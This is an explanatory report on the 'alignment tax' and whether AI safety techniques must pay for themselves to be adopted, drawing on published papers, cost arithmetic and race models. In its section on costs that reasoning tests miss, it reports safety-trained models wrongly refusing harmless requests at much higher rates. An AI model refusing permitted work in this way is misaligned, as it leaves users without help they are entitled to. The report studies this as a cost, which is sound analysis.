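# Must AI safety techniques be commercially viable to be adopted?

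## The claim and what it would take to prove it

An AI safety technique is anything a developer does to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as a training method, a safeguard, a test, a security control or a delay. Most techniques take money, computing power or time, or make the system perform worse. Many AI safety researchers believe that developers will adopt a technique only if these drawbacks are small, because a company that gives up more for safety than its rivals do will lose customers to them. They call the extra resources a safer system requires, compared with an equally capable system built without the technique, the alignment tax or safety tax. The tax can be negative if the technique also makes the product better.

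Ozzie Gooen's *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026) argues against the belief that rivals undercut any laboratory that pays a large safety tax, "so expensive safety doesn't survive the market". This belief affects what researchers work on. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy, calls for research now on techniques that a company could run on a low budget. If the belief is wrong, researchers may be neglecting expensive techniques that developers would have adopted.

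### Two claims in one

The belief combines the claim that developers adopt a safety technique only if it costs them little (low cost is necessary) with the claim that they adopt it once it is cheap enough (low cost is sufficient). Anyone who hopes to get safety techniques adopted purely by making them cheap relies on the second claim. If low cost is necessary but not sufficient, making a technique cheaper removes one obstacle, but developers may still not adopt it.

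A costly safety measure that stayed in lasting use would refute the claim that commercial viability is necessary for adoption. The use has to last because a company may accept the expense through one product launch, then drop the measure when a competitor catches up. A published promise to use a technique does not count as adoption. A cheap measure left unused would refute the claim that commercial viability is sufficient, provided that the measure worked and the developer knew of it.

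It also matters whose adoption is at issue. A company that bears a heavy cost for years shows that it can be done, but its rivals may still refuse, and a technique that only the most careful developer uses gives no protection against the others. Most people who hold the belief also see it as a tendency, not a law, so a single counterexample weakens it without refuting it.

### Where the idea comes from

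The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* refers to *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that appeared on the forum in April 2020. Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with the tax. One is to be willing to pay it, by persuading companies or governments to bear it or helping them coordinate so that they bear it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

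Safety techniques could be adopted either because they sacrifice little efficiency or because developers are willing to accept the sacrifice. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano guesses that society has a good chance of coping if safe systems are 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, and little chance if they are ten times less efficient. He reasons that the advantage of unsafe systems would compound. He estimates that investments ten times as productive as the rest of the economy would multiply their share of influence by 30 to 1,000 within a decade, so even a few people using unsafe systems would soon matter a great deal. If the gap is small, mild pressures might be enough to offset it, such as engineers' preference for projects that they think do some good. On this view, a small efficiency loss makes adoption easier but isn't strictly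 necessary. The claim that safety must be commercially viable also assumes that few developers will ever be willing to sacrifice efficiency for it.

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the commercial argument for that bet in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), where he counts lost performance, development expense and delay as taxes. If several companies have equally capable language models and one aligns its model further but loses some skill in the process, customers who need that skill have a reason to move to a rival, and those who use the model through a programming interface can switch easily. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He mentions DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he adds that the products differed in other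 ways and that this is only a correlation.

Leike argues that even a company without competitors has reasons to avoid the tax. A weaker model is worth less to its customers, high development costs discourage the investment, and each day of delay loses income from people who would have paid for the unaligned version. These reasons seem weaker than the competitive one, because a monopolist that pays the tax loses no customers to rivals, so its leaders can choose to earn less. Leike's competitive argument also applies only if nobody enforces alignment standards on all companies at once.

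Christiano thinks a whole society, with its regulators and informal pressures, could probably bear a 10% gap. Leike thinks a 10% tax might be too much for a single company in a competitive market. These estimates concern different cases, and neither comes from a measurement.

The percentage also depends on how much of the work the tax applies to. Gooen points out that a safety measure which makes an action 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total bill if the developer applies it to 0.1% of actions. Leike makes a similar calculation for AI systems that do alignment research. If the computing for that research would cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%. "Costly" therefore has to mean costly in total, because otherwise any expensive check that a developer runs a few times a year would disprove the claim of necessity. Gooen's proposal works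 only if developers can identify the dangerous tasks, and he concedes that they could not if the risk were spread widely.

Research may not be able to reduce every alignment tax to zero. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, found no mathematical definition of the term in earlier work and proposed one for the loss of capability. Young assumes that a model stores concepts as directions in a space of numbers, with one direction for safety and a set of others for capabilities. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. It ranges from 0, where a developer can make the model safer with no loss of capability, to 1, where every gain in safety requires a loss. Young derives that, if the number of capabilities does not grow too fast, one part of the tax shrinks as models get larger, but another part, which depends on the structure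 of the data, remains. If the assumption holds, some taxes cannot be reduced below a certain level, and a developer facing one of them must accept the loss of capability or forgo the gain in safety.

### Three meanings of "viable"

People who say that a technique must be viable may mean that it must pay for itself. In Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, investors in safety startups, who have a financial stake in the question, argue that philanthropy and regulation alone will not spread safety widely, and that companies selling it must become profitable. The rest of this report uses a definition of this kind. A developer's private return is what the developer itself gains from a technique by avoiding accidents it would have had to pay for, winning customers and keeping staff. The net cost is the alignment tax minus the private return. A technique is commercially viable if its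 net cost to the developer is zero or less, given what the developer's rivals do.

Others mean that the company has a large enough income or a long enough lead to use the technique even if it never earns its money back. Christiano's Arbital essay includes the case of a single careful project so far ahead of its rivals that it can use safe but inefficient AI. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris describes a developer in a less comfortable position. It takes the risks seriously, but a competitor is perhaps a year behind, and it believes that letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous, so it does only as much for safety as its lead allows.

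A third meaning is that the technique fits the budget that the company's leaders will grant to safety, which may be far below what the company could afford. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines ten worried employees at a company that does not take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously. He sometimes gives them 3% of the company's computing power, but even then their measures must not get in the way of anyone else's work, or colleagues will have them removed. Commenters on the essay thought him too hopeful. One put the share at perhaps 0.3% and doubted that any useful measures made nobody's work harder. A technique can therefore cost little money and still be rejected because it needs too much computing power or hinders other people's work.

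As Redwood Research acknowledges, the budget picture is limited because it assumes that the company buys whichever measures reduce the most risk for the money. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will buy what satisfies them. Its choice may then depend less on what a measure costs than on who likes it and how easily outsiders can understand and verify it. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly the more important ones. If he is right, both halves of the belief are doubtful, because a company can adopt an expensive measure that is popular and pass over a cheap one that is obscure.

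Much of the claim's apparent strength comes from switching between meanings of "viable." If the word means only that the developer is willing to pay, the claim is nearly certain, since nobody adopts what they will not pay for, but it is also empty. Even if a company kept a ruinously expensive safeguard for twenty years, a defender of the claim could reply that the company was evidently willing to pay. On the strict definition, the claim is open to dispute, because companies might well keep paying for a technique that loses them money.

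### External harm and the two tests

A technique can lose the developer money and still be worth having, because much of the harm from an AI accident is external, meaning that it falls on other people and the developer does not pay for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The report gives the example of AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent, which harms its victims psychologically and socially. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition could also lead companies to underinvest in safety, and that developers may have to solve a collective action problem to prevent this.

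A developer gains from a safety technique if its private return exceeds the cost, and society gains if the total harm avoided, wherever it falls, exceeds the cost. A technique can meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| | Society gains | Society loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer gains** | The measure pays and is worth having. If low cost is sufficient, developers adopt it unprompted. | The measure pays, perhaps by drawing customers from rivals, but prevents less harm than it costs. |
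| **Developer loses** | The measure is worth having but does not pay. If low cost is necessary, nobody adopts it. | Neither the developer nor the public has a reason to want the measure. |

Training a model to follow instructions belongs at the top left, at least by Leike's account of InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. In one comparison, human evaluators even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the comparison left out content restrictions, which may put customers off.

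*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how a market could end up in the top right corner, odd as that position looks. In its mathematical model, several firms build products on one provider's language model and lose money when it misbehaves. Each firm invests in safety partly to gain ground on the others. If there are enough firms and their products are similar enough, they invest more than would be best for firms and consumers together. On a scale where 0 means unrelated products and 1 means identical ones, the threshold under Tsoy's formula is three firms at a similarity of 0.8 and eight firms at 0.5. Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result has little bearing on the accidents that worry safety researchers most.

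The same model produces the opposite error, at the bottom left. The provider's safety work helps every firm that uses its language model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees, so it may invest too little. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety work, but each bargains over its fee separately, so they never make that payment.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) has one rival and is considering a new safeguard. The safeguard would cost $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%.

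An accident would do $200 billion of harm. The developer would bear $10 billion of this, and the rival would bear $5 billion because the public would lose trust in the industry. The remaining $185 billion would fall on everyone else. The external harm, which includes the rival's loss, is therefore $190 billion.

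## Working out what a technique costs and earns the developer

Whether a technique is commercially viable depends on its alignment tax and its private return. The tax is usually easier to estimate, because a developer can test a model before and after safety training. Much of the return comes from preventing accidents, and it is hard to estimate how many would have happened without the technique.

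### Lost performance, development expense and delay

Lost performance is measured as a lower test score, which does not translate directly into money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike instead measures it by how much more computing the safer model would need, each time someone uses it, to match the score of a model without the technique. If it needs 10% more, the tax is 10%. The model can use the extra computing to attempt a task several times and keep the best attempt. If it always needs two attempts to match the other model's score with one, the developer pays for twice as much computing, so the tax is 100%.

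Leike's next example contains a slip. A developer runs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one attempt on the rest, and Leike puts the tax at 40%. By his own rule, the tax includes only attempts the developer would not have run anyway. Three of the four attempts are extra, so on a tenth of the tasks they add 0.3 attempts per task, a tax of 30%. The 40% figure counts all four attempts, and by that method always running two attempts would be a tax of 200%. The slip doesn't affect his argument, but it is easy to repeat.

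A developer can convert a safer model's loss of skill into a computing cost only if more attempts make up for the loss and the developer can tell which attempt is best. This works better for computer code, which either passes its tests or fails them, than for legal or medical advice. If the model has lost a skill completely, or refuses a task every time, extra computing doesn't help, and the developer has to count the customers it loses instead.

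Development expense covers the code, computing, researchers' time and human labelling that go into making a model safer. Leike guesses, very roughly, that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have cost about the same and taken a smaller share of the budget. He adds that the share may not shrink in practice, because a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

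The third cost is delay. Alignment training of the InstructGPT kind takes several steps in sequence. Developers collect prompts and example answers, train the model on them, collect people's comparisons of the model's answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, train the main model against it, and test the result. OpenAI took about nine months to do this for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, it could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. He warns against assuming that the process will keep getting faster. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need new techniques, such as evaluation with the help of other AI systems, and will have to build the tools for them.

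A developer can trade one of these costs for another. For example, spending more on development can often recover lost performance, and research on reasoning models shows how much difference that can make.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

In early measurements, alignment training modestly reduced models' performance. The first version of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored lower on some standard tests of question answering and translation after this training. OpenAI recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing in text from the model's original training.

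Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One training set, DirectRefusal, pairs each request with a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, uses long chains of reasoning about the request. They then measured the models' accuracy on mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

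The main model, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4% on three reasoning tests before safety training. Training on SafeChain reduced the average to 56.3%, and training on DirectRefusal reduced it to 32.5%. Other researchers had built s1.1-32B from an ordinary language model that scored 40.8%, so training on DirectRefusal more than erased the gain from teaching the model to reason. The table gives all three models' results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the share of harmful answers in brackets.

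| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% (60.4%) | 35.4% (0.8%) | 51.5% (30.8%) |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% (50.7%) | 40.4% (6.3%) | 54.6% (42.1%) |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% (29.5%) | 34.9% (1.2%) | 41.4% (30.5%) |

The accuracy a model loses to a safety technique means little unless one also knows how much safer the model became. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy by only one percentage point, but the model still answered 42% of the harmful prompts. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer.

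Leike's conversion gives a rough estimate of the largest of these taxes. DirectRefusal cut the accuracy of s1.1-32B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 40% to 13.3%. Suppose that each attempt at each problem had an independent 13.3% chance of success, and that the developer could always recognise a correct answer. Three attempts would then produce a correct answer 35% of the time and four attempts 44%, so the developer would need four attempts to get back to 40%, a tax of 300%. The true figure is probably higher, because real problems differ in difficulty and the model may fail at the hard ones every time.

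The training itself was very cheap. On eight high-end graphics processors, Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 minutes for SafeChain. A developer that considered only development expense would therefore choose the DirectRefusal data, which did more damage to the model's reasoning.

Other researchers have since found several ways to reduce the loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety examples harm a model's reasoning because another model or a person wrote them in a different style. They had the model rewrite each example in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained on the rest. Their seven-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training. It averaged 18.5% after ordinary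 training on the DirectRefusal data set and 48.7% after training on the rewritten version. With two other data sets, rewriting raised the average from 21.1% to 42.3% and from 40.7% to 44.1%. These scores were still 9 to 16 points below the original average. Rewriting DirectRefusal also made the model slightly less safe, with an average of 96.3% safe responses on three tests, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training.

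Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, had a different explanation. Ordinary training adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They found that safety training changed the weights in many independent directions, roughly 40 to 100 in most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, although earlier research suggested that refusing harmful requests depends on only one or a few. They therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction to each table of weights is the product of two thin tables, whose width, called the rank, limits how many independent directions can change.

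LoRA made models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with some scores dropping slightly and others rising. A rank of one was enough. LoRA also needs less computing than full training, so it reduces both development costs and the loss of performance. However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only plain harmful requests, not attempts to trick the model. LoRA also did not work well when they applied it to a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Their mathematical analysis suggests this is because a correction that is wider than necessary does more damage to a skill with fewer dimensions, and they take instruction-following to have far fewer dimensions than reasoning.

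A third repair adjusts each training step. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on safety and reasoning tasks together. At every step, the method calculates which change to the weights would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If the safety change partly opposes the reasoning change, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety change. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation treats each step's effect as linear, and the small errors add up over many steps. The researchers prove an upper limit on the total error.

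In tests by Sun and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44% to 93%, while its average on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The fall was larger on one of the two coding tests, from 39.8% to 33.7%. A 671-billion-parameter model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The repair took far more computing than DirectRefusal, which needs ten minutes. For the largest model, it took 500 training steps on 1,024 processors.

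Most of the tax that Huang and colleagues found thus came from their training method, and later researchers avoided much of it. This matters to the claim that safety must be commercially viable, because the tax first measured for a technique is a poor guide to the tax that will last. Most of these experiments used small open models, and all of them added safety training to a finished reasoning model. Frontier developers may combine safety and reasoning training differently, so the tax on their models could be lower or higher.

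### Costs that reasoning tests miss

Sun and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, which they define as the drop in reasoning performance. This definition doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, which can rise even when reasoning ability stays the same. On three sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original seven-billion-parameter model refused 4.7%, and it refused 47.7% after the new safety training. The researchers then added harmless examples to the training, which lowered the rate to 22.3%. The reasoning scores above appear to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores printed beside them match that version's.

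How much wrongful refusals cost a developer depends on how often its customers make requests that trigger them. Researchers choose the requests in these tests because models are likely to refuse them wrongly, so the 22% refusal rate does not apply to all customer requests. If 1% of a developer's traffic looked like the test requests, an increase from 4.7% to 22.3% would add about 0.18 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. That might be tolerable for a general chatbot. A company that sells to doctors, security analysts or novelists would see a much larger share of such requests and could lose many customers.

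The developer can also leave the main model unchanged and have a smaller model screen requests and answers. The main model's test scores stay the same, so they don't reflect the tax. The tax consists of the computing that the developer pays for to screen every exchange and the harmless requests that the smaller model blocks.

Safety training can also reduce a model's helpfulness more for some groups of customers than for others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. They gave both versions harmless prompts that look sensitive, in English and five other languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is the rate at which the copy without refusals wins. Averaged over the other languages, it was 19.3 points higher than in English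 for Gemma-3, 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5, 0.6 points higher for Llama-3.3 and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. The paper's summary says that the "safety cost" is consistently higher for users of other languages, but only two of the four models clearly fit that description. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the gaps for those two shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points.

The name "safety cost" is also somewhat misleading. A win rate of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful, so the safety-trained model is worse only if the rate is higher than that. For Gemma-3 the rate averaged about 17% in English and 37% in the other languages, so the judge found the safety-trained version more helpful everywhere, though by a smaller margin outside English. Part of this advantage may be artificial, because removing a model's refusals can damage it in other ways. Gemma-3's score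 on ordinary English tasks fell from 75.6 to 73.2 when its refusals were removed.

To avoid that problem, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point. Both were trained on the same 60,000 general examples, then one on 20,000 safety examples in English and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples. In English, the judge preferred the version without safety training 58% of the time, so the safety training did make the model less helpful in that language. In the four other languages tested, the judge preferred the version without safety training 42% of the time on average.

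Refusals explained only part of these differences. On the prompts closest to the border of what is harmful, the alignment tax largely followed the refusal rate. On the easier sets, both versions usually answered, and the judge's preference depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were. A developer that counts refusals and tests in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate its alignment tax.

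### When a tax must exist

The successful repairs raise the question of whether better methods could eliminate every tax, which Young answers with a theory of safety and capability directions. In this theory, safety training shifts the model's internal state by a limited distance, B. The shift increases safety to the extent that it points in the safety direction, and increases or reduces capability to the extent that it points along or against a capability direction.

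If safety and the capabilities lie at right angles, the developer can put the whole shift into safety without changing any capability. If they overlap, it can still use the part of the safety direction that no capability shares. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B × √(1 − τ), where τ is Young's tax rate. This is 71% of the maximum safety gain at a tax rate of 0.5, half at 0.75, and zero at 1. Whether the developer must give up any capability therefore depends on how much safety it wants as well as on how entangled safety is with the model's skills.

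The tax rate is a squared quantity, so it measures how strongly safety and capability overlap but not whether they help or hinder each other. If the safety direction points against a capability, increasing safety beyond the free amount reduces performance. If the two point the same way, they improve together, which Young calls a negative tax. A high tax rate is therefore a disadvantage for the developer only when safety and capability conflict.

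Under one set of assumptions, the tax rate is approximately τ₀ + m/d, where τ₀ is the overlap that comes from the structure of the data, m is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model has to fit many concepts into limited space, and d is the number of dimensions available. With 100 such capabilities, m/d is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000.

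Young suggests that developers plot the tax on each task against model size. If the tax keeps falling, larger models will solve the problem, but if it levels off, the developer faces a lasting trade-off. Sun and colleagues tested several sizes, but they used more training data for the larger models, so their results cannot show the effect of size alone. The results also show no trend. Average ability rose by 1.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 at 7 billion and rose by 0.5 at 14 billion.

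### A tax that changes with capability

Young's theory concerns a fixed safety goal, but more powerful systems may need more safety. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the tax as varying with a technology's capability. For each level of capability, he asks how much investment in safety is needed to avert the danger. He measures safety and capability by their inputs, such as money or months of research, so he can express the tax as a ratio. A 10% tax means investing a tenth as much in safety as in capability.

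Some problems have solutions that stay cheap once found. For example, builders can use fire-resistant materials in buildings much larger than those the materials were first meant for. Other problems grow with the technology, as in computer security, where each new system gives attackers new ways in. Most cases mix the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every message slightly longer.

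Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to start low, because weak technology does little harm, then rise to a peak and settle at a lower level. Around the peak, society has to pay for research into how to make the technology safe as well as for the safety measures, but once the research is complete, it pays only for the measures. He thinks whether developers and governments can manage the problem depends most on the height of the peak, and then on how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and how high the final level is. The problem should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but the world will need what he calls "very serious coordination" if safety at some point needs a thousand times as much investment as capability. He guesses that for AI the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman.

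His curve is a conceptual sketch, not based on measurements. It also adds up everybody's spending, including research that a university or a charity might pay for, so a high point on it need not mean a high cost for any particular developer. Even so, it shows a weakness in the strategy of making safety cheap. A technique that costs 1% today may fail on a later model or need so much more work that it costs 50%. Leike's expectation that present techniques will stop working on more capable models supports this concern. If developers adopt only what is cheap, they may do well for years and then balk at the cost when it peaks, which is when safety matters most.

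The level of risk that people accept also changes the curve. A little more spending may improve safety a lot when the danger is well understood. But if nobody knows how hard the problem is, as Cotton-Barratt thinks may be true of AI, a cautious developer and a relaxed one could estimate very different taxes for the same system.

### What the developer gets back

Some safety work pays for itself by making the product better. The clearest case is the small InstructGPT model, which people preferred to the original GPT-3 even though GPT-3 was about 135 times larger. The computing needed to produce each word grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so the smaller model cost around 1% as much to run. By Leike's conversion, this is a large negative tax. He explains that a model that has only had its initial training is hard to use because it hasn't been trained to help anyone. He also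 notes that studies of alignment taxes by Anthropic, DeepMind and Google sometimes found that alignment training raised scores on standard tests.

People who believe in negative taxes can generalize from such cases. They can argue that customers want a system that does what they ask, tells the truth and doesn't embarrass them, and that alignment research produces such systems. On this view, safety and commercial success mostly go together, and competition pushes developers towards safety. This explains why every major developer now trains its models to follow instructions, which would be puzzling if alignment were purely a burden.

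However, the argument covers only what customers notice. A chatbot user can tell at once whether it has followed an instruction, but not whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, and suffers no loss if it does. A model can therefore have a negative tax on helpfulness, as InstructGPT did, and a positive tax on the safeguards that protect other people.

Rare disasters are just as hard for customers to see. In the invented example, a developer would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a serious accident if it lacked the safeguard, and a 90% chance if it had it. Most customers who watched either company for those ten years would see nothing go wrong and could not tell which was safer. They might still pay for safety if an outside body tested the systems and published results they trusted.

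Business customers have more reason to care, because they bear some of the harm themselves. A bank whose chatbot misleads its clients or leaks their data may face complaints and lost business, so it should be willing to pay its AI provider for a more reliable model, but only up to roughly the amount of its own losses. The InstructGPT comparison measured people's preferences, but not how much extra they would have paid for what they preferred. The DALL·E 2 case is at best weak evidence that some customers prefer fewer safeguards.

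Insurance can turn a small chance of a large loss into a regular bill. Suppose an insurer covers everything the developer would lose in an accident and charges exactly the expected loss. A safeguard that cuts the expected loss by $100 million then cuts the premium by $100 million. Counting both the lower premium and the avoided losses as benefits to the developer would count the same money twice. The premium falls only as far as the insurer can measure the safeguard's effect. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, the premium stays the same, and the developer saves nothing by avoiding accidents because the insurer already covers those losses.

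A developer may also find it easier to hire and keep people if they believe it acts responsibly. It would then save money on higher salaries, recruitment and projects that stall when experienced staff leave. These savings depend on what employees think of a safety measure, so a modest safeguard that they admire could save more than an effective one that few of them know about.

### The invented developer's accounts

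In the invented example, the safeguard's yearly cost of $300 million could have three parts. The developer spends $3 billion a year on the computing that serves its customers, and the safeguard makes the model 7% more expensive to run for the same performance, which adds $210 million. The team that builds and maintains the safeguard costs $60 million. The safeguard also delays each year's new model by ten days, and the developer loses $3 million for each day of delay, or $30 million in total.

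A safety technique saves the developer money when it prevents accidents. Cutting the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point is worth $100 million a year.

| Item in the invented example | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Lost performance, as extra computing | $210 million |
| Development expense | $60 million |
| Delay | $30 million |
| **Alignment tax** | **$300 million** |
| Private return from accidents avoided | $100 million |
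| **Net cost to the developer** | **$200 million** |

The developer breaks even if the safeguard costs $100 million. If it costs $300 million, it is commercially viable only if customers, staff or other sources bring in another $200 million a year.

Even if the safeguard removed the risk altogether, it would cost the developer more than it saved. Preventing a 2% yearly chance of losing $10 billion is worth $200 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. The developer could break even if engineers cut that cost by two-thirds, or if an accident cost it $30 billion instead of $10 billion. Whether it could lose that much depends partly on what the company is worth and how much the law can make it pay.

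The $100 million figure is also less certain than the table suggests. A developer can measure its computing bill, but it can only estimate the fall from 2% to 1% in the chance of an event that has not yet happened. If the safeguard cuts the risk by only half a percentage point, the break-even cost drops to $50 million. A manager who wants to reject the safeguard and a colleague who wants to adopt it could each reach the answer they prefer by choosing a different defensible estimate.

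## How rivals change the decision

The invented developer's calculation did not include what its rival would do. Suppose now that the two companies are the same size, that either can install the safeguard, and that research has cut its cost from $300 million to $120 million a year. An accident still costs the company that causes it $10 billion and the other company $5 billion, so a safeguard at one company saves that company $100 million a year and the other $50 million. A company that installs the safeguard alone loses $60 million of business a year to its rival, because its product is slower or refuses more requests.

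The table shows one company's yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with the case where neither company adopts. The other company faces the same figures.

| Invented example | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts** | +30 | −80 |
| **Company does not adopt** | +110 | 0 |

If both companies adopt safeguards, each pays $120 million, saves $150 million from the two safeguards combined, and loses no sales to the other. If only one adopts, it pays $120 million, saves $100 million, and loses $60 million of sales to its rival. The rival pays nothing and gains those sales, plus $50 million from the adopter's greater safety.

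Each company does better by not adopting, whatever the other does. It gets $110 million rather than $30 million if the other adopts, and $0 rather than −$80 million if the other doesn't. So neither adopts, although each would be $30 million better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither company can gain by changing only its own choice.

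Whether or not its rival adopts the safeguard, a company deciding alone gains $100 million from fewer accidents and loses $60 million of business, so its break-even cost is $40 million. If a law or an enforceable agreement binds both companies to the same choice, the break-even cost rises to $150 million. At any cost in between, both companies want the safeguard in general use, but neither will install it first. The research that cut the cost from $300 million to $120 million therefore didn't change either company's behaviour. It did mean that a binding agreement would leave each company $30 million a year better off, when before it would have left each $150 million a year worse off.

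The companies might cooperate without a binding agreement because they face the same choice every year. Each could install the safeguard and threaten to remove it for good if the other cheats. A company that cheats gets $110 million instead of $30 million in the first year, but nothing after that. Cheating doesn't pay if the companies value a dollar next year at 73 cents or more today. If a company needs two years to notice that its rival has cheated, the figure rises to 85 cents. The threat fails if one company expects to win the whole market before the other can respond.

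All of this depends on the $60 million of lost business, and there is little real evidence on that figure. Leike's comparison of DALL·E 2 with its less restricted rivals fits the theory but, as he warns, is only a correlation. Differences in price, ease of access or picture quality could have produced the same gap in adoption. Offering similar customers the same model with and without the restrictions would be a better test. Some customers might even prefer the restricted version, in which case the adopter would gain business from its rival.

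### Races with one winner

Some researchers expect the first very powerful AI system to give its developer such an advantage that second place is worth little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models such a race. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

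A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When differences in ability mostly decide the race, a team gains little by cutting safety.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety with n teams is μ/(en), capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, calculated from the report's formulas.

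| Teams and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, though Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Less enmity makes the race safer. For two teams with μ at 1, halving enmity lowers the three risks in the first row to 0%, 56% and 42%.

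More surprisingly, a team has less reason to cut safety to a minimum when it doesn't know how close its rivals are. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster.

The model supports the strategy of reducing the competitive disadvantage of safety, because a higher μ means that safety lowers a team's chance of winning by less. It doesn't support the claim that this disadvantage must be zero. In the second row of the table, teams that don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, choose complete safety, although this lowers their score by a full point when capabilities range only from 0 to 2. They accept this loss because the model assumes that a disaster would destroy their own prize, which makes the private return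 on safety very large. A developer that expected to survive an accident with most of its business intact would choose less safety.

A later model reaches a bleaker result. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players that could each deploy an AI system worth V at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose D, whichever of them deployed it. The second player gets a share S of the value of a safe system. The expected payoffs are:

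- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when being first is worth more than being second. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their decision. Players therefore deploy once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

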